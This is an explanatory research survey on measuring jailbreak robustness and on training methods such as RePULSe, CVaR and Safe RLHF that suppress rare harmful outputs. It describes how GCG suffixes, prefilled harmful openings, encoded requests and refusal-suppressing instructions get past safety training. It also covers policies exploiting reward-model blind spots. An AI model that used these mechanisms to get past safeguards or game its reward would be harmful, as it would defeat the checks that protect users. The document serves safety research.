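At the second stage, details that papers often don't report can change the result. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several chat templates, token filters and levels of numerical precision, all of which a careful researcher might have chosen. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Omitting the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, reduced the rate from 77% to 47%. On Llama 2 7B chat, mishandling a whitespace token in the target text lowered GCG's success rate by 28%. This error is hard to notice because the token is often invisible in the output.

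For the third stage, they ran two popular judges on about 5.3 million outputs. The gap between the attack success rates from the two judges varied by up to 25% depending on the attack and up to 24% depending on the model. It varied considerably even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B model, so the choice of judge can favour one model over another.

Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small tests are useful. They take few resources to run, and in one study 50 prompts were enough to show that attacks tailored to a model could succeed very often. But small tests are much less suitable for ranking two models with similar attack success rates.

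### How judge errors change the ranking

The effect of judge errors is easiest to see with one output per request. Let s be the true success rate, t the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. Then

expected measured rate = t·s + f·(1 − s)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two models and the judge labels about 80% of each model's outputs correctly, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful outputs and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, but catches 90% of the second model's harmful outputs and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones. Equal judge accuracy is therefore not enough for a fair comparison. A tester who knows both of the judge's error rates for each model can solve the formula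 for s and recover 50% in both cases, but estimating those rates requires human labels for each model's outputs.

Sampling more outputs per request makes a false alarm more likely. If the judge independently flags 1% of harmless outputs, a model that never misbehaves will appear to fail on 39% of requests with 50 outputs per request, and on 98% with 392 outputs per request.

Changing the judge can reverse a ranking of commercial models. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when a rule-based judge scored the responses, but 64% and 36% when a language model scored them.

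### Jailbreaks that succeed only on paper

Some judges overstate success because they check only whether the model refused. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, examined jailbreaks that avoid a refusal but obtain nothing useful. They tried to reproduce a report that just translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time, but the full answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

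Their judge, StrongREJECT, has a language model decide whether an output is a refusal and rate how specific and convincing it is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the two ratings range from 0 to 1. To test this scoring method, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 outputs and compared their median ratings with the scores of several automated judges. The table's last column gives the rank correlation between each judge's ordering of jailbreak methods and the human ordering, for attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

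| Judge | Average score minus human score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.39 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | −0.161 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.012 | 0.85 |

Searching for refusal phrases exaggerated success and tended to rank worse jailbreaks higher. Souly and colleagues suspected that the jailbreaks that best suppress refusals also make a model less capable. They tested 37 methods on Dolphin, a model without safety training, and on GPT-4o, which they gave harmless exam questions. Refusals should have little effect on either test, but the methods that most reduced refusals in safety-trained models tended to produce worse answers in both.

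An empty jailbreak, in which the model complies but gives no useful harmful information, still shows that a prompt can suppress refusal. It counts as a failure of training if the aim was to stop the model from agreeing to harmful requests, but not if the aim was to keep it from giving useful harmful information. Two studies with different aims can therefore report different attack success rates without either being wrong.

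*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six newer and older judges on the same human-labelled outputs. On a set of 400 that included refusals, StrongREJECT agreed with the human labels 89.5% of the time and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. JADES, a newer judge that splits each request into sub-questions, reached 92.3%, though its developers also created that set. On a second set of 330 outputs without refusals, the JailbreakBench judge was right 85.5% of the time, but labelling every attack as failed would have been right 78% of the time. Only 65% of the attacks the judge labelled successful had succeeded.

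*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse performance by judges. The study collected human ratings for 6,642 outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, mostly during attacks on four open-weight models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four other judges did little better than chance. This doesn't contradict Mu's results, because selecting flagged outputs removed the clear refusals, which are easy to judge. The low accuracy applies to outputs that already look like successes, but these determine the reported success rate. In one comparison, an attack that samples many altered prompts had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some behaviours they were nearly unanimous but wrong.

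### Harmful answers that small judges miss

Judges can also err in the opposite direction. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) attacked Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B with 900 prompts each and gave the same outputs to eight language models acting as judges. Each judge labelled every output as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The table shows five of the judges.

| Judge | Qwen: compliant | Gemma: compliant | Qwen: not refused | Gemma: not refused |
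|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 38.4% | 20.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.7% | 0.9% | 52.4% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% | 52.0% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% | 58.7% | 32.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% | 61.2% | 34.3% |

The highest compliance rate that any judge gave Qwen is about 25 times the lowest. For Gemma, the ratio is about 22 if we exclude Llama-3.1-8B, which labelled none of the outputs compliant. Yet Llama-3.1-8B's labels matched those of the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of Gemma's outputs. Labelling every output a refusal would have produced almost as much agreement, because the reference judge labelled 71.6% of them refusals. Of the 128 outputs that the reference judge labelled compliant, Llama-3.1-8B labelled 96 evasive and 32 refusals.

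Bin Safi attributes this to the labelling instructions, which describe evasive answers as retreating into fiction or general overviews without giving harmful detail. Many jailbreaks ask for harmful content as a story or historical account, and the small judges seem to have based their labels on the form. The finding covers small general-purpose models that answer with one of four labels, so it may not apply to classifiers trained for this task. Without the three smallest judges, the largest ratio on either model fell to 2.7.

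These errors also affect the comparison between the two models. All eight judges gave Qwen a higher compliance rate than Gemma, but the size of the gap varied. Qwen's rate was nearly twice Gemma's when Gemma-2-9B was the judge, and only about a tenth higher when Claude Opus 5 was. In a sample rated by humans, the rates were 27.1% for Qwen and 28.2% for Gemma, but the sample was too small to establish which was higher. Reporting how often the judge used each label is a simple precaution, because a judge that labels hundreds of responses evasive and hardly any compliant needs checking.

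### When the reward model is also the judge

Researchers may use the same reward model to train a policy and to classify its outputs as undesired, as Zhao and colleagues did in their ten-prompt test of RePULSe. Training could then improve the policy's measured results by shifting it towards bad outputs that the reward model fails to detect.

The nervous speaker from earlier sections can illustrate this. Suppose the reference model insults the speaker once in 1,000 replies, and the reward model misses 1% of the insults, perhaps the sarcastic ones, and scores them like kind replies. It scores the other insults 10 points lower. The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty then gives these results:

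| | Reference model | Optimal policy, λ = 2 | Optimal policy, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised insults per 100,000 replies | 99 | 0.67 | practically 0 |
| Missed insults per 100,000 replies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of insults the reward model catches | 99% | 40% | practically 0% |

Training has reduced the share of insults that the judge catches from 99% to 40% or less, although the judge hasn't changed. Its accuracy on the reference model's outputs therefore doesn't predict its accuracy after training. The share also differs between the two trained policies, so the comparison between them is unfair. If the reward model preferred sarcastic insults to kind replies by 2 points, sarcastic insults would make up about 18% of the optimal policy's replies at λ = 0.2, but a test with the same reward model would still find almost no insults.

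There is good evidence that reward models have such blind spots. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to write outputs that one reward model scored highly and a second scored poorly. They counted an attack as successful if the first reward model scored the output higher than an ordinary one but people preferred the ordinary one. Success rates against three leading reward models ranged from 79% to 100%. One model gave high scores to outputs that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

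Ordinary reward training doesn't search for blind spots so deliberately. When Bukharin and colleagues simply trained a policy for three times as long as was best for quality, its outputs met the same standard only 18% to 24% of the time. The examples show that outputs with obvious defects can receive a high reward, and that optimisation can find such outputs. But the defects are in the quality of the writing, so the examples don't show that the reward models would overlook insults or dangerous instructions.

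Adding about 1,000 of the adversarial outputs to the reward model's training data as rejected examples let policies trained with it keep improving for two to three times as many steps. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. However, it can only find outputs on which the two reward models disagree, so any errors they share would remain.

A test that uses the training reward model measures whether the policy now produces fewer outputs that this reward model scores low. To support a broader claim, the tester needs a judge that was not used in training, and people should check some of the outputs that the reward model scored highly. A second reward model may help, but not if it learned the same mistakes from similar data.

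### How much can ten attacks show?

Even a perfect judge can't make up for too few attacks. The Clopper–Pearson interval, the method behind the range of 42% to 58% above, includes every true success rate that is reasonably compatible with the result. If 3 of 10 attacks succeed, the lower limit is the rate at which three or more successes would have a 2.5% chance, which is about 7%. The upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would have a 2.5% chance, about 65%. If none of the ten succeeds, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit satisfies

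(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 31%

| Successful attacks | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21% to 40% |

Suppose ten attacks on each of two models produce three successes against one and none against the other. If the models were equally vulnerable, all three successes would be against the same model about 21% of the time, so this result is weak evidence of a difference. That chance drops below 5% only when there are at least five successes against one model and none against the other.

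These calculations assume that the ten prompts are a random sample from the requests of interest. If the tester chose them by hand, the intervals give little information about other requests. Sampling 1,000 outputs per prompt doesn't solve this problem, because each prompt still contributes only one success or failure.

### What a comparison has to state

- The behaviour that counts as a success, with the judge's exact instructions or reward threshold.
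- The source and number of the prompts, how the testers selected them, and whether either model trained on similar ones.
- The attack and search budget for each model, including the number of outputs per prompt and whether a single success is enough.
- The system message, chat template, numerical precision and sampling temperature.
- The judge's error rates on each model's outputs under attack, according to human checks, and how often it used each label.
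- Any role that the judge or a related reward model played in training the policy or guiding the attack.
- A confidence interval for the difference between the two success rates.
- How often each model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would get a perfect robustness score.

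## What happens when training targets low-reward outputs directly?

Ordinary reward training slows down as an undesired output becomes rare, because the policy hardly ever samples it. RePULSe (Zhao et al., NeurIPS 2025) trains a second model to write such outputs, then makes the policy less likely to produce them. Zhao and colleagues also attacked the resulting policies with GCG to test whether suppressing rare outputs makes a policy more robust.

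### Finding the outputs

The text with the lowest possible reward is a poor target, because the policy may have practically no chance of writing it. RePULSe instead aims at a distribution that weighs low reward against the policy's own probability:

σ(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp(−β r(x, y))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and β sets how strongly the distribution favours low rewards. Suppose the policy writes one insult to the nervous speaker with probability 1 in 10,000 and another with probability 1 in 10 million, and both have a reward of −6. The first insult is 1,000 times as likely as the second under σ. The ratio of each insult's probability to that of a kind reply with a reward of 3 is exp(9β) times as large under σ as under the policy, or about 8,100 times when β is 1. Zhao and colleagues generally got the best results with β between 5 and 30.

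The target σ changes as the policy learns. Once training has suppressed one kind of insult, σ shifts towards others that are still likely under the policy. In a brief test, a target based on the fixed reference model did worse. A target that kept only outputs below the reward threshold also did worse, perhaps because a batch with no such outputs gives the second model nothing to learn from.

Sampling from σ exactly would require a sum over every possible output, so RePULSe trains a language model q to approximate it. This model can start as a copy of the policy and trains alongside it. Its training minimises KL(σ ‖ q), which penalises q heavily for missing outputs that are likely under σ. Minimising KL(q ‖ σ) instead could leave q producing one reliable insult and no others. The training method adapts one that Zhao et al. used in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential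 Monte Carlo* to sample undesirable outputs from a pretrained model.

Importance weights correct for the remaining difference between q and σ. Each sampled output gets a weight proportional to

π(y | x) · exp(−β r(x, y)) / q(y | x)

and the weights for each prompt add up to one. For example, suppose the policy insults the speaker once in 100,000 replies, q does so half the time, the insults score 3 points lower than the other replies, and β is 5. In a batch with equal numbers of insults and acceptable replies, the insults carry about 97% of the weight.

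The policy's update then has two parts:

update ∝ average over π of (r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x) − α · average over σ of ∇ log π(y | x)

The first part is ordinary REINFORCE. The second part lowers the log probability of the outputs found using q, and α sets the strength of this part. Zhao and colleagues had first tried applying REINFORCE to those outputs too, with the outputs' average reward as the baseline. That failed because the least bad output in a bad batch beats the average, so the policy soon learned to write moderately bad text.

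Since the weights always add up to one, the second part lowers the probability of some output on every prompt, even when q produces nothing harmful. On harmless prompts, q tended to produce nonsense.

### Why the decline becomes exponential

The earlier example with two outputs shows what the added term changes. The undesired output has probability p and a reward lower by Δ, and the adjustable scores are θᵤ for the undesired output and θₐ for the acceptable one. Suppose that σ puts all its weight on the undesired output. The gradient of log p is 1 − p with respect to θᵤ and −(1 − p) with respect to θₐ, so the added term contributes

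dθᵤ/dt = −α(1 − p) and dθₐ/dt = α(1 − p)

The log odds of the undesired output equal θᵤ − θₐ. With both parts of the update, they fall at a rate of

2Δp(1 − p) + 2α(1 − p) ≈ 2α when p is small

A steady fall in log odds is an exponential fall in probability:

p(t) ≈ p(0) · e^(−2αt)

With α = 0.1, each tenfold reduction takes about 11.5 units of time, whereas in ordinary training each one takes ten times as long as the one before.

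The exponential decline depends on the choice of loss as well as on finding the bad outputs. A common alternative, the unlikelihood loss, is −log(1 − p), and its gradient shrinks in proportion to p. Even if q supplied the undesired output at every step, the log odds would fall at a rate of only 2αp, and p would again decline slowly, as 1/t. Zhao and colleagues avoided this loss because it does little to suppress tokens that are already unlikely.

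The undesired output must also keep most of the weight under σ. Its share is

p · e^(βΔ) / (p · e^(βΔ) + 1 − p)

which starts to drop once p approaches e^(−βΔ). With β = 5 and a reward gap of 10, that point is about 1 in 5 × 10²¹ and makes no practical difference. With a gap of 2, it is about 1 in 22,000, after which the decline slows down again. RePULSe therefore has the same weakness as ordinary reward training with insults so subtle that the reward model scores them only slightly lower.

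The second model must differ from the policy because these formulas describe averages, while training uses samples. If the policy supplied the outputs, most batches would contain no undesired output once p was small, and the added term would instead lower the probability of the worst acceptable outputs. Zhao and colleagues compared RePULSe with this variant and found that RePULSe, with its separate second model, achieved better trade-offs at low rates of undesired outputs.

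### The toy test

In the two-token experiment on DistilGPT2, a toxicity classifier provided the reward. Success was measured separately, by the probability of a bad output, defined as one containing any of about 20 listed tokens, mostly swear words. RePULSe kept lowering this probability throughout training and ended with a far lower one than the standard methods, which stalled.

All the methods reached nearly the same average reward, but average reward was a poor measure of quality. Without a KL penalty, the trained policy typically completed the prompt by writing one neutral word twice, such as "member member". When Zhao and colleagues added a penalty with λ = 10, the outputs stayed varied. RePULSe still made bad outputs less likely than REINFORCE with a modified reward did, at a similar average return (reward minus the KL penalty).

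### Return against bad outputs

Two larger experiments used chat models and a reward threshold.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Longest output | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| KL weight λ | 0.2 | 2 |
| Output counts as bad below | −5 | −7 |
| Held-out prompts × samples | 10,000 × 5 | 2,500 × 4 |
| Training runs per method and setting | 10 | 5 |

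Both experiments trained on a mix of 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts. RePULSe samples from two models at each step, so each step takes about twice as much computation as in the other methods. For a fair comparison, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples. RePULSe therefore made half as many policy updates as the others, with two passes over the prompts instead of four.

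They then plotted each method's average return on held-out prompts against its share of bad outputs. RePULSe offered a better trade-off for SmolLM where bad outputs were rarest, and it also did so for Llama. The advantage grew when all methods made the same number of policy updates.

The failures in these tests were much more common than the one-in-a-million failures that motivate the method. Zhao and colleagues also measured the average return of the worst 0.01% of SmolLM's outputs and the worst 0.3% of Llama's, and RePULSe again did better. They chose these percentages so that the rewards would resemble those of outputs below the thresholds, which suggests that bad outputs occurred at very roughly these rates. At a rate of 0.01%, 50,000 samples contain about five bad outputs, so a single SmolLM run gives a noisy result, and the comparison depends on averaging ten runs.

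Zhao and colleagues point out that, with a KL penalty, any policy that produces fewer bad outputs than the optimum must have a lower return. The unavoidable loss is small, however. Let p* be the probability of a bad output under the optimal policy π*. The best policy with no bad outputs at all is π* with those outputs removed and the rest rescaled. From the earlier formula for the penalised objective, its return is lower by

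−λ log(1 − p*) ≈ λp*

With λ = 2 and p* = 0.3%, that is 0.006 points. Zhao and colleagues found that setting α too high reduced the average return too much. Most of that loss probably comes from side effects on acceptable outputs rather than from removing bad ones.

RePULSe's advantage also depends on how close training is to convergence. With weaker KL penalties, training takes longer to converge, and RePULSe after two passes was far behind the standard methods after four. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to overtake them eventually, but lacked the computing power to test this. A developer whose policy is still improving quickly may gain more from further training with a standard method.

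### The attack test

To test robustness, Zhao and colleagues chose ten held-out prompts by hand, covering a variety of harmful requests, and gave each a fixed target opening. They ran GCG for 250 steps with a 10-token suffix, both half the usual values. They then sampled 1,000 outputs for each attacked prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one output scored below the threshold.

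The RePULSe paper plots the attack success rates without listing the numbers, and says only that RePULSe "appears to reduce" the success rate and may make the policy more robust. RePULSe improved the trade-off between return and attack success for SmolLM, and did so for Llama at higher values of α, which put more weight on suppressing bad outputs.

The policy fails this test if even one output in 1,000 is bad, so a lower attack success rate means that the probability of a bad output fell to around 1 in 1,000 or less on some attacked prompts. Suppose a suffix makes a bad output 1% likely under an ordinary policy, so that the attack almost always succeeds. If RePULSe cuts the odds a hundredfold on that prompt too, the attack succeeds only about 10% of the time. But if the suffix makes a bad output 99% likely, the same cut still leaves a 50% chance per output, or about 500 bad outputs in 1,000.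 A lower success rate can therefore result from a general reduction in small probabilities, and doesn't by itself show that the policy resists a strong attack.

Averaging over several training runs reduces the noise from training, but it doesn't make up for having only ten hand-picked prompts.

The fixed targets may also favour RePULSe. They are openings in which the model starts to comply, and the second model also learned to comply with harmful requests. RePULSe may therefore have made these openings especially unlikely, which would make GCG's task harder, while leaving it possible to elicit the same harmful answer in other forms. A more demanding test would choose separate targets for each policy from the bad outputs that are still most likely under that policy, which the second model could readily supply.

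Scoring outputs with the training reward model is also a problem, and it affects some methods more than others. RePULSe concentrates on the outputs that this reward model scores lowest, so it has more opportunity than ordinary training to shift the policy towards bad outputs that the reward model doesn't score low.

The attack results are promising, but they come from experiments on two models with at most about a billion parameters, and nobody appears to have published a replication or a test at larger scale. Zhao and colleagues expect the second model's search to become harder with larger models, and with policies that already misbehave rarely, since rare misbehaviour gives the second model few examples to learn from. They also warn that, because the second model is trained to be harmful, a capable one would be dangerous if it leaked.

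### Heavier penalties and the worst few per cent

A simpler way to target bad outputs is to change the reward, for example to

r′ = r − c · exp(−βr)

This hardly affects high rewards but makes low ones much lower. With c = 1 and β = 0.5, a reward of 3 becomes 2.8 and a reward of −6 becomes −26, so the gap between the kind reply and the insult roughly triples. In the two-output case, tripling Δ triples the speed of training, but p still declines as 1/t.

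Zhao and colleagues derived how this method relates to theirs. If RePULSe drew its outputs from the policy, its added term would on average be equivalent to subtracting

α · exp(−β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

from the reward, where Z(x) is the average of exp(−βr) over the policy's outputs. As bad outputs become rarer, Z(x) shrinks and the penalty on each of them grows. A fixed c has no such effect. In the experiments, the modified reward gave a worse trade-off than RePULSe at low rates of bad outputs.

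Another approach, from finance and risk-sensitive control, is to train on only the worst outcomes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 20%. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) adapts CVaR to reward training. The method begins with full batches so that the policy can learn from successes, then gradually drops the outputs with the highest returns until only the worst share of each batch is used for updates. The researchers tested shares between 20% and 40%.

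In the two-output case, an undesired output with a small p is five times as common among the worst 20% of outputs as among all outputs, so training on that share is about five times as fast. The table compares the time needed for successive tenfold cuts when Δ = 10, assuming exact averages instead of samples.

| Probability of the undesired output | Ordinary training | Gap increased tenfold | Worst 20% only | RePULSe, α = 0.1 |
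|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 450 | 45 | 90 | 11.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 4,500 | 450 | 900 | 11.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 45,000 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 11.5 |

Choosing a smaller share would speed up training further but would mean discarding more samples. To train on the worst millionth, a developer would have to discard 999,999 of every million outputs.

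Chaudhary and colleagues tested their method mainly on GPT-2, which had to continue hostile film reviews in a positive tone and toxic comments in a harmless one. On the most negative film-review prompts, the original model's average sentiment score was −2.61, compared with −1.16 after ordinary reward training and −0.44 after risk-averse training. The last two scores varied considerably over three runs (standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51). Risk-averse training also did better on both toxicity tasks and, in a single run, on film reviews with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The models became slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews.

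These gains are on difficult prompts rather than rare outputs. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the objective of risk-averse training separately for each prompt, as the average return of that prompt's worst outputs. In practice, Chaudhary and colleagues select the worst outputs from a batch that mixes many prompts, so most of them come from hostile prompts. This may well help on prompts that already elicit bad behaviour often, but it does little about an insult that has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing on a friendly prompt, because that insult is almost never in the batch.

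### Where the removed probability goes

RePULSe's added loss can keep falling indefinitely because log p has no lower limit. The loss also doesn't specify which outputs should become more likely instead. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (2019), an early study of chatbots, used a similar approach to make malicious replies less likely. Almost every word in those replies became less likely, including harmless ones such as "I" and "shall".

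*Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi, 2024) gives the policy an explicit target distribution at each position. Where an annotator or classifier has marked a token as bad, the target is the original model's distribution with that token's probability set to zero and the rest rescaled. Suppose the original model assigns 50% to "good", 30% to "fine" and 20% to an insulting word. If the insulting word is marked, the targets are 62.5%, 37.5% and 0%. At unmarked positions, the target is the original distribution. A single pass through the model gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so training can compare the whole distribution with its target at each position.

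They tested this on T5, a 220-million-parameter model they had trained to reply to online comments. The table shows versions of each method that cut toxic replies by at least three quarters. The similarity score, BLEU, measures how much a reply's wording overlaps with the original model's reply.

| Method | Toxic replies | Similarity (maximum 100) | Stray "??" in the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.2% | 100 | 4 |
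| Lowering log probability | 1.8% | 13.6 | 136 |
| Unlikelihood loss | 1.7% | 37.1 | 1,122 |
| Targeted negative training | 1.0% | 60.2 | 3 |

The second row uses the same kind of loss as RePULSe's added term, combined with ordinary training on the acceptable tokens. RePULSe has reward training and usually a KL penalty to limit the damage, but that row's result shows why average return alone is not enough to check for side effects. A BLEU score or a count of garbled outputs would help.

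The new method was less successful at reducing made-up claims in summaries. On a one-billion-parameter version of PaLM 2, it offered a better trade-off than the older losses until it had removed about half of these claims, after which removing more was difficult. The older losses could remove more, but they produced more garbled text.

Targeted negative training is also poorly suited to very rare outputs. Its examples come from the original model's replies, which seldom include such outputs. In the two-output case, one version of its loss equals the unlikelihood loss, so its effect weakens as p shrinks. Another version needs a target probability above zero for numerical reasons, and Zhang and colleagues set it at about one in a million.

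Rescaling can also make other bad outputs more likely. If a marked insult has a probability of 90%, an unmarked insult 1% and a kind word 9%, removing the marked insult raises the unmarked one to 10%. A second model like RePULSe's could search for such unmarked outputs, and Zhao and colleagues leave open which loss to use for suppression, so a developer could try combining the two methods. The hard part would be controlling where the probability goes without losing the exponential decline.

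### Limits on average harm

Constrained methods separate harmfulness from the rest of the reward. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), a reward model scores helpfulness and a cost model scores harmfulness. The policy has to maximise average reward, minus the KL penalty, while keeping the average cost below a limit τ. Training turns the limit into an adjustable penalty:

average reward − μ · (average cost − τ)

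The weight μ rises while a running average of the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

The cost model has a clear advantage over a reward threshold because a cost of zero is intended to mean the same thing on every prompt. Comparisons between outputs can't guarantee this alone, but *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that the training data also include labels for whether each output is safe. An additional term in the loss pushes the cost above zero for unsafe outputs and below zero for safe ones. The drawback is that a third model has to be trained, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises the extra memory and computing power this requires.

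A limit on average cost is a weak safeguard against rare outputs. Chaudhary and colleagues object that good outputs can offset bad ones. If a harmless reply has a cost of −2, a harmful one has a cost of 10 and the limit is zero, the policy can be harmful in one reply out of six and still meet the limit. A stricter limit reduces that share, but a one-in-a-million output hardly changes the average. Training also still relies on the policy's own samples. Once the average cost is safely below the limit, μ falls and the pressure on the remaining harmful outputs weakens.

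*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable weight with a fixed one and penalises only the excess:

average reward − w · max(0, average cost − τ)

It argues that the adjustable version guarantees the limit only for an average of the policies that training passes through, and that nobody can usefully average the parameters of large models this way. With a suitable fixed weight, the final policy itself should meet the limit. This guarantee is stronger, but it still covers only the average cost. When the average is below the limit, the penalty and its gradient are zero, so this term does not push the policy to make its remaining harmful outputs rarer.

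*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two newer methods that do more than limit the average cost. HC-RLHF replaces that limit with a probabilistic guarantee at a chosen confidence level, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. Constraining the distribution could rule out the offsetting in the example above. But a guarantee based on ordinary samples doesn't cover outputs too rare to appear in them, or an attacker's prompts.

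## Why do models tuned on human preferences stay open to jailbreaks?

A model fine-tuned on human preferences can refuse almost every harmful request made in plain words and still be easy to jailbreak. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B chat 330 harmful requests, and their judge found no harmful answers. When they attacked the model with GCG, 36.5% of the attacks succeeded. Some explanations of this gap concern the aims and data of training, and others concern how little training changes the output or the network. These explanations overlap, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the causes as insufficiently understood.

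### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes in *Jailbroken*. The first, competing objectives, arises because developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, instructions about the style of an answer can rule out the usual ways of refusing, so the model can refuse only by disobeying them. The second, mismatched generalisation, arises because a model's abilities extend further than its safety training. Pretraining covers a vast range of text, including unusual formats and encodings, while safety training covers far fewer prompts. A model may therefore understand an encoded request without having learned to refuse it.

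Wei and colleagues based attacks on both ideas and tested them on two leading models of the time. They used 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety tests and labelled the answers by hand.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Instructions that rule out typical refusals | 25% | 16% |
| The same instructions reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Only the request encoded | 9% | 0% |
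| Only the answer encoded | 6% | 3% |
| Request and answer both encoded | 34% | 38% |
| Best combination of attacks | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

The reversed instructions are a useful control because they are about as long and odd as the originals but don't discourage refusal. They never worked as jailbreaks, which supports the idea of competing objectives.

The best evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4. When both the request and the answer were encoded, it gave harmful answers to only 3% of requests, and 91% of its answers were unclear because it couldn't handle the encoding. GPT-4 could handle it and was therefore more vulnerable to this attack, although some role-play attacks worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Wei and colleagues also cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role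 play. It resisted every role-play attack, but this training didn't protect it against other kinds of attack. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the same idea by combining attacks that a model can resist individually.

Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data will not remove either cause. New abilities create new kinds of prompt for safety training to cover, and the conflict between aims is part of the training objective. The KL term, for instance, penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model even on prompts where the reference model gives harmful answers.

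The researchers had no access to the models' weights or training data, so they could confirm their explanations only indirectly. They also counted any on-topic answer as a success, even a poor one. The two causes are also hard to separate. Encoding the request alone worked noticeably less well than encoding both request and answer, which suggests that unfamiliar input was not the whole problem. Encoding the answer also removes the words that normally begin a refusal, and those words matter a great deal.

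### Safety in the first few tokens

Llama 2 7B chat began 96.1% of its answers to the 330 harmful requests with one of two stock phrases of refusal or apology. Qi and colleagues put such phrases at the start of answers from pretrained models with no safety training, then let the models continue. Depending on the phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama 2 7B, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma 7B. In ordinary text, a refusal is seldom followed by the refused help, and models learn this pattern in pretraining. Safety training can therefore prevent most harmful answers by changing only how an answer begins.

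Qi and colleagues then measured where in an answer training had changed the model. They took harmful answers to the 330 requests and calculated, after each token,

KL(π(next token | request, answer so far) ‖ π₀(next token | request, answer so far))

where π is the chat model and π₀ the pretrained one. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the pretrained model would.

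This helps explain how a behaviour can be very rare yet easy to elicit. The probability of an insult to the nervous speaker is the probability of its opening words times the probability of the rest given those words. Suppose training cuts the probability of the opening from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million but leaves the probability of the rest at 90%. The insult becomes a thousand times rarer, but any prompt that brings back the opening words will still produce the whole insult nine times in ten. GCG usually optimises a prompt to produce this kind of opening.

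Once a model almost always begins with a refusal, it hardly ever samples a harmful opening. Reward training then gives it almost no feedback on what should follow such an opening, and so does little to change the probability that it continues harmfully after one. Human demonstrations don't provide this training either, since people rarely write an answer that starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal.

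Qi and colleagues trained a model to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the model learned to refuse at once, and half the time after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier answers. The model then diverged more from the pretrained model on later tokens than before, and several attacks became less successful.

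| Attack | Original chat model | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, the 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, the 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
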